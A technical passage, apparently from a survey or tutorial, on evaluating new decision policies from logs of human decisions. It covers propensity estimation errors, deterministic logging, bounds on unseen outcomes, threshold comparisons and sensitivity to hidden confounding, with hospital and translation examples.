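The first bracket is the relative error in the weight, and the second is the error in the reward model. In the example with 100 cases, the analyst's estimate of B's propensity was half the true value, so the relative error for B is 1. The crude reward model predicts 0.54 for B when the truth is 0.7. The target policy chooses B half the time, so B contributes $0.5\times1\times0.16=0.08$ to the bias. Action A adds 0.002, and the total bias of 0.082 accounts for the estimate of 0.68. Inverse propensity weighting is the special case $\hat r=0$, where the second bracket is the whole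 reward.

The bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small when both are modest. If the weights are off by 10% and the reward predictions by 0.1, the bias is at most about 0.01. For a single decision, this also gives a rough guide to how accurate the propensities must be. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat r$ each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the propensities stay well away from zero, the product of the errors shrinks faster than the noise. At 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so fairly crude models may be adequate. But the errors multiply within each context. In contexts with few records of an action, the reward model tends to be worst and relative errors in the propensity are most likely, so the bias can be larger than the average errors suggest.

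The standard recipe fits the propensity model and the reward model separately, each to predict its own target as well as possible. When the logging policy is unknown, Lee and Paik's method first fits the propensities by maximum likelihood. It then chooses the reward model that minimises the large-sample variance of the final estimate, taking into account that the propensities are also estimates. Errors about rare actions count more in this fit because they are multiplied by large weights in the final estimate. Lee and Paik proved that if the propensity model has the right form, no doubly robust estimator that fits its propensities by maximum likelihood has a lower large-sample variance than theirs.

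Raghu and colleagues also tested how much the propensity model matters in practice. They randomly split the sepsis patients into two halves and treated the clinicians' decisions in one half as the target policy, so they could calculate its value from those patients' outcomes. They then estimated this value from samples of 200 patients in the other half. With weighting alone, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network. With a doubly robust estimator, the errors were 2.04 and 2.02, so the choice of propensity model hardly mattered. The reward model alone had a much lower error, 0.177. In a harder split, only patients who never received blood-pressure drugs defined the target policy. The reward model was poor in this split, and the doubly robust error was 3.90 with either set of propensities. Weighting with nearest neighbours had a lower error, 2.04.

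### Long sequences of decisions

A patient in intensive care may pass through 15 or more decisions. The weight of the whole sequence is the product

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid x_t)},$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions and $x_t$ includes any relevant history. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out how far errors in $\hat\mu$ can carry. If every estimated propensity is within a fraction $\delta$ of the true one and rewards are never negative, the relative bias of inverse propensity weighting is at most

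$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\delta}\Big)^H-1.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 11% for one decision, 69% for five and 386% for 15.

The bias can reach this limit. In one example, the human chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of $H$ steps. The reward is 1 if the human takes the first action every time and 0 otherwise. The target policy always takes the first action, so its value is 1. If the analyst estimates the propensity of that action as 0.45 instead of 0.5 at every step, the expected estimate is $(1/0.9)^H$. With 15 steps, this error of five percentage points per step raises it to 4.86.

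This is the worst case because every error has the same sign. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel, though the weights still become less reliable as the sequence grows. Matsson and Johansson measured the effect on simulated sepsis patients, where they could find a policy's true value by running it. Over sequences of 15 decisions, with rewards of −1 for death and 1 for survival, the value estimates were wrong by 0.40 on average when the propensities came from a neural network, and by 0.46 when they came from a model with ten prototypes. Some of this error is sampling noise, which would remain even with perfect propensities.

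A probability model that is accurate enough for evaluating one decision can therefore be useless for evaluating a week of treatment. The doubly robust estimator is less sensitive to these errors if its reward model is good, but its corrections still multiply the probability ratios across steps. The analyst can also reduce the problem by evaluating shorter sequences or choosing target policies that differ from the human's choices at only a few steps.

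### When an estimate beats the true probability

Estimated propensities can give better results than the true ones. Suppose a log has ten records from a single context. The human had a 0.5 probability of taking action A each time, and happened to take it seven times. Every reward is 1, so the policy "always A" has a value of 1. Weighting each A record by the inverse of the true propensity, $1/0.5=2$, gives an estimate of $7\times2/10=1.4$. Using the observed frequency of 0.7 instead gives each A record a weight of $1/0.7$ and an estimate of 1.0, which is correct.

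The true propensity describes what happens on average over many logs, but this log has too many A records. Counting adjusts the weights to the log at hand. In general, putting the observed share $n_a/n$ into the formula for one context gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i)}{n_{a_i}/n}\,r_i=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\bar r_a,$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average logged reward of action $a$. The random number of times the human took each action has dropped out. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the result in these terms: weighting with counted propensities is secretly a doubly robust estimator, with the average rewards as its reward model.

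They also showed that it can help to include context the human ignored. Suppose a coin toss assigns treatment A or B to each of 50 mild and 50 severe patients, and A happens to go to 30 of the mild ones and 20 of the severe ones. Mild patients have a reward of 1 and severe patients 0, whatever the treatment, so "always A" is worth 0.5. The true propensity and the overall frequency of A are both 0.5, and using either gives an estimate of 0.6. Calculating the frequency of A separately by severity gives propensities of 0.6 for mild patients and 0.4 for severe ones, and the estimate becomes $30/(0.6\times100)=0.5$. A variable that predicts the reward is therefore worth including even if it didn't influence the decision.

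Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, tested the idea on sequences of decisions. In a small grid world, propensities estimated from the evaluation log itself gave lower errors than the true ones at every sample size. Propensities estimated from a separate log did worse than the true ones, especially in small samples, because the result then contains the chance error of both logs. In the ten-record example, if a second log of ten happened to contain A four times, the estimate would be $7/(0.4\times10)=1.75$.

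The advice to fit and predict on separate folds suits flexible models, while counting, or a model with few parameters, can safely use the same data for both. A neural network can overfit and, in the extreme case, give every recorded action a probability of 1, which would make the estimate in the ten-record example 0.7. Hanna and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks on simulated robots. The value estimates were too high early in training and too low later, and the network that best predicted held-out actions did not always give the most accurate value estimate. For a flexible model, cross-fitting with a doubly robust estimator is safer. It also sacrifices little accuracy, because a good reward model already corrects for chance variation in the log.

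With sequences, the analyst must also decide how much history to include. Zhou and colleagues studied a logging policy that depends only on the current state, and asked what happens if the fitted model also conditions on the previous $k$ steps. If the model class includes the true policy, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting is

$$\frac{V_k}{n}+O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2H}}{n^{3/2}}\right),$$

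leaving out factors for the size of the rewards and the smallest propensity. Here $C$ is the largest possible weight for one decision. The variance term $V_k$ falls or stays the same as $k$ grows, so a longer history helps in large samples. The second term reflects bias in finite samples. It disappears faster as the log grows, but it rises with $k$ and explodes with the length of the sequence: for $C=2$ and ten decisions, $C^{2H}$ is over a million. This is only an upper limit, but their simulations of balancing a pole on a cart showed the same trade-off. A longer history generally increased the bias, and it lowered the total error once the samples were large.

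The benefit of including more history also depends on the estimator. A doubly robust estimator with a correct reward model gains nothing from it in large samples. A longer history increases the error of methods that avoid long products of probability ratios by comparing how often each policy reaches a given state and action. With human logs, the first concern is usually bias, because clinicians react to earlier events. The model has to include any history that influenced both the decision and the outcome, regardless of its effect on variance.

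None of these techniques corrects for confounding. Matsson and colleagues note that the variation left after fitting a good model reflects differences in medical practice only if the recorded state includes every confounder. On the one-doctor ward, the weights from a perfectly calibrated model would pass every check, but the estimate would still be biased, even with a million records.

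## What can be learned when the human always makes the same choice?

Suppose a hospital scores every patient's risk from 0 to 10. The doctors always follow a written rule that patients who score 7 or more get a drug and nobody else does. The hospital wants to know how many patients would survive if it lowered the threshold to 4. The reward is 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise.

| Risk score | Share of patients | Current rule | Survival in the log | Proposed rule |
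|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 40% | No drug | 95% | No drug |
| 4 to 7 | 30% | No drug | 70% | Drug |
| 7 and above | 30% | Drug | 60% | Drug |

Overall survival in the log is 77%. The two rules agree on 70% of patients, who contribute $0.4\times0.95+0.3\times0.6=0.56$ to the proposed rule's value. In the middle group the drug's propensity is zero, so the log has no record of how the drug affects these patients.

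Inverse propensity weighting does not detect this, because it only uses the propensities of actions that appear in the log. Patients in the middle group get a weight of 0, everyone else gets a weight of 1, and the estimate is 0.56. That would be correct only if the drug killed every patient in the middle group. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, in general, the estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the target policy would earn from untried actions.

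Counting the missing rewards as zero makes the estimate depend on how the analyst codes the outcome. If survival is 0 and death is −1, the estimate becomes −0.14, which corresponds to a survival rate of 86% and makes the proposed rule look better than the current one. Sachdeva and colleagues found that this method learned much worse policies when they shifted rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Self-normalisation gives a survival rate of 80% under either coding, but it assumes that the middle group would do as well on the drug as the other patients do on their current treatment.

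With the true propensities, the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and the shortfall of 0.3 is the share of the target policy's choices that nobody has tried. A fitted classifier can hide part of this gap, because most classifiers never return a probability of exactly zero. Suppose one assigns a probability of 0.9 to each action the doctors took and 0.1 to the alternative. Every propensity then appears to be well above zero, and the largest weight is only 1.11. The average weight rises to 0.78 and the estimate to 0.62, even though the data contain no new information about the drug.

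### Partial gaps and deterministic logging

A log has *deficient support* if overlap fails for the target policy. Overlap can fail for only some cases. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the example of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients. Doctors may still vary in how they treat the other patients, for whom weighting works.

The hospital's log is an example of *deterministic logging*, where each context always receives the same action. Any policy that departs from the doctors' choices therefore takes actions that were never tried in those contexts. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) point out in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* that a new drug no doctor has ever prescribed is even harder to learn about, because the log has no reward for it in any context.

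A log alone can't prove that a propensity is zero. If none of 300 similar patients received a drug, the true propensity could still be about 1%. A written rule can settle the question if people follow it. Without one, the analyst has to judge whether an action was forbidden or just rare. This is harder when the log records more variables, because fewer patients are similar on all of them.

### Bounds without assumptions

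The log still limits how good or bad the proposed rule can be. Let $m(x,a)$ be the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$, as before. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that the log can identify and a part that it can't:

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,m(x,a)\Big]}_{V_{\text{seen}}}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,m(x,a)\Big].$$

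Let $D$ be the share of the target policy's choices that fall on untried actions:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\Big].$$

If every reward lies between $\ell$ and $h$, then so does every unknown mean in the second part, which must therefore lie between $\ell D$ and $hD$. Hence

$$V_{\text{seen}}+\ell D\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\text{seen}}+hD.$$

For the hospital, $V_{\text{seen}}=0.56$ and $D=0.3$, so survival under the proposed rule is between 56% and 86%. The interval is 0.3 wide because the rule differs from the doctors' choice for 30% of patients and rewards run from 0 to 1. A million more records would let us estimate the two ends more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together. A better estimator wouldn't either, because the log would be the same whether the drug killed or saved everyone in the middle group.

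The change from the current rule is $0.3\times(m-0.70)$, where $m$ is the unknown survival rate of the middle group on the drug. It lies between −0.21 and 0.09. Under deterministic logging such an interval always includes zero, because the untried action might do exactly as well as the human's choice, so these bounds alone can never show that a different choice would do better. They can still justify a change if the costs of the actions are known. If a treatment costs more than its largest possible benefit is worth, dropping it is an improvement whatever the unobserved outcomes would have been.

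A narrower range of estimates requires either an assumption or new decisions that try the missing actions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps the number of these new decisions to a minimum.

### Extrapolating with a reward model

A reward model predicts the missing outcomes. Suppose that survival on the drug falls steadily from 66% at a score of 7 to 54% at a score of 10. A straight line fitted to these patients predicts average survival of 72% for the middle group on the drug, which gives the proposed rule a value of 0.776. A curve that follows the same line above 7 but stays flat at 66% below 7 gives the rule a value of 0.758. The current rule's value is 0.77, so lowering the threshold is an improvement under the first model and a mistake under the second, although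 both fit the treated patients equally well.

The doubly robust estimator can't choose between them, because the middle group has no records of the drug that could correct either prediction.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested how much this matters by hiding some of the input variables from the reward model. They used image-classification and credit-card data, with some actions removed from the log. When the reward model had all the variables, the doubly robust method learned good policies on both datasets. As they removed variables, this method and the others that relied on predicted rewards became substantially less accurate. A method that only limited how often the new policy could take untried actions was unaffected, because it didn't use a reward model.

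Extrapolation is easier to defend when evidence from outside the log, such as a known relation between dose and effect, supports the assumed shape of the curve. Otherwise, readers can't tell from a single predicted number how much of it depends on assumption.

### Limiting how quickly rewards can change

A weaker assumption is that similar patients have similar outcomes under the same treatment. A *Lipschitz* limit makes this exact. If $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two contexts, the mean rewards of an action may differ by at most $L\,d(x,x')$. Every context $x'$ where people took the action then restricts the contexts where they didn't:

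$$\max_{x'}\big[m(x',a)-L\,d(x,x')\big]\;\le\; m(x,a)\;\le\;\min_{x'}\big[m(x',a)+L\,d(x,x')\big].$$

Suppose survival on the drug can change by at most 5 percentage points for each point of risk score. Patients with a score of 6 are one point away from the nearest treated patients, 66% of whom survive, so their chance of survival on the drug is between 61% and 71%. Averaged over the middle group, the limits are 58.5% and 73.5%. The proposed rule's value then lies between 0.736 and 0.781. This interval is less than a sixth as wide as before, but it still includes the current value of 0.77.

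The answer depends on $L$, and the log can only show that a choice of $L$ is too small. Survival among treated patients changes by 4 points per point of score, so an $L$ of 3 points would contradict the data, but no record can confirm that 5 is enough below the threshold. Khan and colleagues tested different limits on a yeast protein dataset for which they knew the true answer. With samples of 10,000 records, the intervals contained the true value, to within a margin of 0.01, in 97% of trials at $L=3$ but only 9.5% at $L=2$. At $L=2$ the fitted rewards usually violated the limit even where there was data, so no valid interval existed. A limit of 5 was also safe, but so loose that two cases differing by 0.2 on one variable placed no restriction on each other.

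The method also needs a lot of data when there are many variables. Khan and colleagues proved that in the worst case the squared error of an estimated bound can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ is the number of variables. At that rate, halving the squared error with eight variables takes about 32 times as many records. Someone must also decide how to measure the distance between patients, and it's far from obvious whether a ten-year age gap should count for more than a failing kidney.

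### A rule that changes only where it is safe

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses such bounds to choose a new rule. For every action that the old rule never took, the method assumes the worst reward that the bounds allow. It then picks the rule with the highest value under these assumptions. If no rule beats the old one in the worst case, the method keeps the old rule.

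Suppose survival without the drug at the hospital falls from 85% at a score of 4 to 55% at a score of 7. At $s$ points below the threshold, untreated survival is $0.55+0.10s$, and the lowest possible survival on the drug is $0.66-0.05s$. The drug is therefore certain to help when $s$ is below about 0.73. The safe choice is to lower the threshold from 7 to about 6.3, which would save at least 4 more patients per 1,000. Lowering it to 4 might save more patients or cause more deaths.

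The guarantee holds only if the assumed limit is right. With finite data, the method must also allow for sampling error, so it replaces each known mean with an endpoint of a confidence interval, which makes it more cautious.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive when deciding whether to release people before trial. The assessment adds up points for items such as pending charges and earlier convictions, and flags a person as at risk of committing a new violent crime at 4 points or more. The points fully determine the flag, but the judge may decide either way. An earlier experiment randomized whether judges saw the whole assessment in 1,891 cases, but no judge saw a flag for someone with 3 points.

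The analysis compared cases in which the judge saw the assessment with cases in which the judge did not, so the researchers could assume a limit on how quickly the effect of the assessment changes with each point, instead of on how quickly crime rates change. They set each limit at three times the largest jump in that effect between neighbouring scores. For unflagged people the limit was 0.047 per point, which was tight enough to draw some conclusions about people with 4 or 5 points. For flagged people it was 1.3 per point, which hardly restricts the effect, since the effect can only lie between −1 and 1.

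If a new violent crime is assumed to be between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the method recommended raising the threshold to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the threshold at 4, which shows only that the data don't justify a change. These results depend largely on how harmful a flag is assumed to be, because the effects remained uncertain. The data were also too noisy to support any change to the assessment's overall recommendation on bail.

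*Partial identification via conditional linear programs* extends the same worst-case reasoning to other settings where the data give only bounds on a policy's value, including unmeasured confounding.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A sharp rule creates something close to an experiment at its boundary. Patients who score 6.9 and 7.1 are nearly the same, but only those who score 7.1 get the drug. In the example, survival jumps from 55% just below the threshold to 66% just above it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the drug raises survival by 11 percentage points for patients at the boundary. Social scientists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

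*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to rules with many variables and several actions. The method replaces the propensity at a point with its average over a small neighbourhood. Deep inside a region where the rule always chooses the same action, the average is still 0 or 1, but on a smooth boundary between two actions it is one half. When a rule is too complicated for a formula, an analyst can draw random points near each case, run the rule on them and count how often it chooses each action. The method estimates the difference in reward between two actions from cases near their shared boundary.

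To evaluate a policy that departs from the rule elsewhere, Narita and colleagues assume that this difference is the same in every context. For the hospital, that gives $0.77+0.3\times0.11=0.803$. This is above 0.781, the highest value the smoothness limit allowed, so the two assumptions can't both be right, and we can't tell from the log which is wrong. They conflict because a constant benefit would require survival on the drug to rise by 10 percentage points for each point of score below 7, as untreated survival does, and the smoothness limit allowed only 5. Without the assumption of a constant difference, the estimate applies only at the boundary, but it is still useful for a small change such as moving the threshold to 6.8.

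Narita and colleagues used the method on data from Mercari, an online marketplace whose software decides deterministically which customers get a coupon. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

Their method requires that the analyst know the rule and be able to run it on new inputs, and that nobody has adjusted the scores to get a particular result. If nurses who are worried about patients scoring 6.9 repeat a measurement until the score reaches 7, the patients just above the threshold will be sicker than their records suggest, and the comparison will make the drug look less effective than it is.

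### Finding variation somewhere else

Suppose a neighbouring hospital already treats everyone who scores 4 or more, and 75% of its middle group survives. If the same share would survive with treatment at the first hospital, the proposed rule would have a value of 0.785. But the neighbour may have better nursing, which raises its patients' survival rate by 5 percentage points whatever the treatment. In that case, only 70% of the first hospital's middle group would survive with treatment, the proposed rule would have a value of 0.77, and lowering the threshold would not improve survival.

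Natsubori and colleagues split each site's rewards into an effect shared by a group of similar sites and an effect specific to the site. They pool the group's records and weight them by how often the group as a whole took each action, adjusting for differences in the mix of cases. They then use a reward model to correct for the effect specific to the target site. The method needs overlap only within the group, so the target site's own log can be completely deterministic.

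The estimate is biased if the reward model's errors for the borrowed actions differ between the sites. In the example, an analyst could measure the neighbour's 5-point advantage among patients whom both hospitals treat alike, and subtract it. That would work only if the advantage is the same in the middle group. The bias also depends on which sites are grouped together. Natsubori and colleagues suggest grouping sites by their average reward, which generally worked well in their experiments on recommendation data. Grouping hospitals this way could be misleading, since a bad hospital with healthy patients may have the same survival rate as an excellent one with very sick patients.

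Tamano looks for variation in the past instead. Two patients may both score 5 on Monday, but by Tuesday one has worsened to 8 and gets the drug. Given only Monday's score, the drug has a positive propensity, so weighting is possible again. But the treated patients are now the ones who got worse, and a reward model has to account for that. The method is unbiased if, for patients with the same Monday score and the same treatment, the model's error doesn't depend on Tuesday's score. This condition is weaker than requiring a perfect reward model, but it also covers combinations of Tuesday's score and treatment that never occurred.

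Even when a website always shows the same ranking to the same kind of user, the log can vary because those users may click on different items. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use this variation to weight each reward. The weight is the probability that the user clicks on the item under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one. In their example, an item has a 20% chance of a click under the old policy and a 48% chance under the new one, so its weight is 2.4. Ordinary weighting fails in this example because the log contains only one of the six possible rankings.

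This approach works only if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of being clicked under the old one. It also assumes that what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the other items in the list. Analysts must also estimate the click probabilities, though only their ratios have to be accurate.

### What the translation experiments showed

Deterministic logging was once a practical obstacle for machine translation. A commercial system shows users only its best translation, since a random choice would often be worse. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, asked whether such logs could still improve a system. They used the phrase-based translation models of the time and simulated user feedback by comparing each logged translation with a human one. They measured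 quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference.

On transcripts of German talks, their best method raised the score from 22.8 to 24.8, while a system trained on the human translations themselves reached 25.6. On French news, the gain was 1.1 points. Logs with randomly sampled translations gave similar improvements, and the researchers concluded that deterministic logging was acceptable for this purpose.

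With no propensities to divide by, the simplest objective is to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the logged translation of sentence $x_i$. This has a bad solution, as Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved. If all the rewards are positive, the maximum comes from giving every logged translation a probability of 1, however poor it is. Suppose three translations have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Copying all three gives the highest possible score, 0.53, and the system learns nothing from the differences in reward.

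Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the probabilities, so raising the probability of one logged translation reduces the weight of the others. Raising the probability of the one with a reward of 0.2 now lowers the score. But this objective also has a bad solution, because it reaches its maximum of 0.9 if the system keeps the first translation and gives the other two a probability of zero. The system must then translate those two sentences differently, and the objective does not prevent it from choosing translations worse than the logged ones.

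The best method adds a reward model that scores every candidate translation, including those no user saw. Training then shifts probability from poor logged translations towards candidates with high predicted rewards. Lawrence and colleagues call both the reward model and self-normalisation smoothing, but only the reward model provides information about unlogged translations, since self-normalisation just helps to rank the logged ones.

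Language also made extrapolation unusually easy. The same phrase occurs in many sentences, sometimes in a good translation and sometimes in a bad one, so the log contains variation in phrases even though each sentence has only one translation. A model that scores phrases can apply what it learns from one sentence to another. The hospital's log has no such variation, because nobody with a score below 7 received the drug.

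The researchers measured the 2-point gain by checking the new system against human translations, not by estimating its value from the deterministic log. To evaluate systems from logs, they assumed that a company could sample translations at random for a small share of its traffic. Even with 10,000 such records, the average errors of their estimates ranged from about 1 to 8 BLEU points, and most were larger than the 2-point gain. A deterministic log can therefore help to train a better system, but other data are needed to confirm the improvement.

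The approach also worked with feedback from real people. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) trained a neural network that turns questions about maps into database queries. Users marked parts of each logged query as right or wrong, which took them 16.4 seconds on average. The trained system significantly outperformed the original. Unlike a single reward for the whole query, this feedback shows which parts need to change, but it doesn't supply the correct replacements.

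### When people follow written rules

Most of these methods were designed for software, whose rule an engineer can inspect and run again. A written rule that a person applies exactly can also be inspected and run again. If the log contains every input to the rule, the propensities are known to be 0 or 1, and the person can't have reacted to anything unrecorded, which removes the problem of the one-doctor ward. The assumption-free bounds, the smoothness limits and the safe-policy method then apply. Threshold comparisons do too if nobody adjusts the scores, and borrowing from other sites can work where their written rules differ.

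Click-based weighting carries over only where people produce ranked lists, as when an editor arranges a news site's front page. It doesn't carry over to medical treatment, because patients don't choose from a list their doctor has ranked. The translation methods suit decisions made of many reusable parts, but they still need a reliable reward model for anything people haven't tried.

People also break their own rules. Suppose doctors give the drug to 2% of patients in the middle group despite their rule. The log now appears to have overlap, and each of these patients gets a weight of 50 under the proposed rule. But if the doctors chose them because they looked unusually ill, as on the one-doctor ward, the estimate could be worse than a valid interval 0.3 wide.

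## What if the human saw something the log does not record?

A hospital has 1,000 patients with identical charts. Half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can see the severity at the bedside but never write it down. The doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Patients | Treated | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
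| Severe | 500 | 450 | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 500 | 50 | 95% | 90% |
| Everyone, true average | 1,000 | 500 | 77.5% | 65% |
| Everyone, estimated from the log | 1,000 | 500 | 63.5% | 85% |

Treatment helps both groups, and treating everyone would save 125 more patients than treating no one. But 450 of the 500 treated patients were severe cases, so only 63.5% of the treated survived. Most of the untreated were mild cases, and 85% of them survived. With a propensity of 0.5 for this chart, all three estimators return those two survival rates and rank the policies in the wrong order, as on the one-doctor ward.

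More data doesn't help. With 1,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval for survival under treatment runs from about 0.59 to 0.68, which excludes the true value of 0.775, and a larger log would only narrow the interval. The doctors' preference for treating severe cases doesn't have to be strong, either. If they treated 65% of severe patients and 35% of mild ones, the log would still show higher survival without treatment (0.725) than with it (0.7225).

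*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) motivates its method with a real case, hormone replacement therapy. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, women who took the hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the randomised trial that ran alongside it, heart disease rose so much among women given the hormones that researchers stopped that arm early. One common explanation is that women who chose the hormones also exercised more and ate better, which the data did not capture. The hidden factor made this treatment look better than it was, whereas the one in the hospital example makes a treatment look worse.

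### Testing whether people knew more than the log

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for hidden information that treats each human decision as a prediction. To test doctors' decisions, for example, the analyst pairs patients whose records are identical, then swaps the two decisions in each pair with probability one half. If the doctors used only the recorded information, with some random inconsistency, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The analyst repeats the swapping many times and counts how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the doctors probably knew something that the log does not record.

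They tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom physicians had either hospitalised or sent home. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The record consisted of the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients.

The physicians hospitalised 86% of patients, and their decision matched the outcome in 55% of cases. A rule that hospitalised everyone with a score above 1 matched it in 60%, and caught 98% of the bad outcomes compared with the physicians' 99%. The physicians still had information that the score lacked, even though the rule looks better on accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical items, swapping the decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of these, the physicians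 had hospitalised the patient who later had a bad outcome and sent the other home. A split this lopsided would be extraordinarily unlikely if each of the 44 were a coin toss.

The hidden information could be quite ordinary. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and a physician can ask whether a patient takes them. But they aren't among the nine items, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them either.

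Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, which is a serious limitation for off-policy evaluation. In the severity example, swapping would reveal a strong link between treatment and death, but a harmful treatment would produce the same link without any hidden information. Even the emergency study has this problem, because admitted patients are more likely to have an urgent procedure in hospital, although counting later returns to hospital reduces the problem.

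The test also needs close matches, which are rare when a log has many variables, and it can easily miss hidden information in a small sample. Of 100 pairs, only six were informative, and they split five to one, with a p-value of 0.061. A positive result also doesn't measure how much the hidden information could bias an estimate.

### Limiting how much hidden information can matter

Analysts can't measure the confounding from the log, so they assume a limit on it and work out which conclusions survive. The most common version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It concerns the odds of an action, meaning the probability that the person takes it divided by the probability that they don't. As before, let $u$ stand for the information outside the log, and write $p$ for the propensity $\mu(a\mid x)$. The model assumes that learning $u$ multiplies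 or divides the odds by at most Γ:

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid x,u)}{1-\mu(a\mid x,u)}\Big/\frac{p}{1-p}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

An inverse propensity minus 1 is the inverse of the odds, since $1/p-1=(1-p)/p$. The limit on the odds is therefore also a limit on the correct weight for each record of the action:

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\mu(a\mid x,u)}\;\le\;1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1p-1\Big).$$

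If $p=0.25$, the usual weight is 4. With $\Gamma=2$, the true propensity could be anywhere from 14% to 40%, so the correct weight could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. With $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden information and the weight is exactly 4.

In the severity example, the odds of treatment are 1 given only the chart, 9 for a severe patient and 1/9 for a mild one, so the true Γ is 9. The correct weights are $1/0.9\approx1.11$ for treated severe patients and $1/0.1=10$ for treated mild ones. These weights give the correct survival rate for treating everyone, 0.775, but no one can calculate them without knowing which patients were severe.

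Some papers use Γ for a different quantity, the largest ratio between the odds for two patients with the same chart. By that definition the example has a Γ of 81, so values from different papers aren't always comparable.

### How much would overturn the false ranking?

As Γ rises above 1, the estimate for each policy widens into an interval. The false ranking holds as long as the best possible result of treating everyone is below the worst possible result of treating no one.

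Kallus and Zhou let every weight vary within its limits and use the self-normalised estimate. They proved that the extreme result always comes from sorting the records, giving those on one side of a cut-off their lowest weight and the rest their highest. When patients either survive or die, this is easy to do by hand. With $p=0.5$, the weights lie between $1+1/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma$. To make treatment look as good as possible, treated survivors get the highest weight and treated patients who died get the lowest. To make no treatment look as bad as possible, the weights go the other way:

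$$\text{best for treating everyone}=\frac{0.635\,\Gamma}{0.635\,\Gamma+0.365},\qquad \text{worst for treating no one}=\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.15\,\Gamma}.$$

The two are equal when $\Gamma^2=(0.85/0.15)/(0.635/0.365)\approx3.26$, so the ranking survives until Γ is about 1.80.

These bounds are wider than they need to be. An inverse propensity is the number of patients that each record represents, so the weights of the treated records should add up to the hospital's 1,000 patients. At $\Gamma=1.8$, the weights above add up to about 1,170. Normalising them to 1,000 lowers the weight of each treated patient who died to 1.33, below the model's minimum of 1.56.

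A *sharp* bound is the tightest one that the data and the assumption allow. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, use sharp bounds that keep every weight within its limits and also get the total right. In the example, 182.5 treated patients died on average, and each represents at least $1+1/\Gamma$ patients. Likewise, 75 untreated patients died, and each represents at most $1+\Gamma$. For values of Γ up to 5.7, this gives

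$$\text{best for treating everyone}=1-0.1825\Big(1+\frac1\Gamma\Big),\qquad \text{worst for treating no one}=1-0.075\,(1+\Gamma).$$

These meet at $\Gamma=0.1825/0.075\approx2.43$. If the treatment did nothing and the doctors could foresee exactly who would die, the odds of treatment among the patients who died would be 182.5 to 75, or about 2.43. Weaker hidden information could not account for the whole difference between treated and untreated patients.

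| Γ | Treating everyone (truth 0.775) | Treating no one (truth 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.850 |
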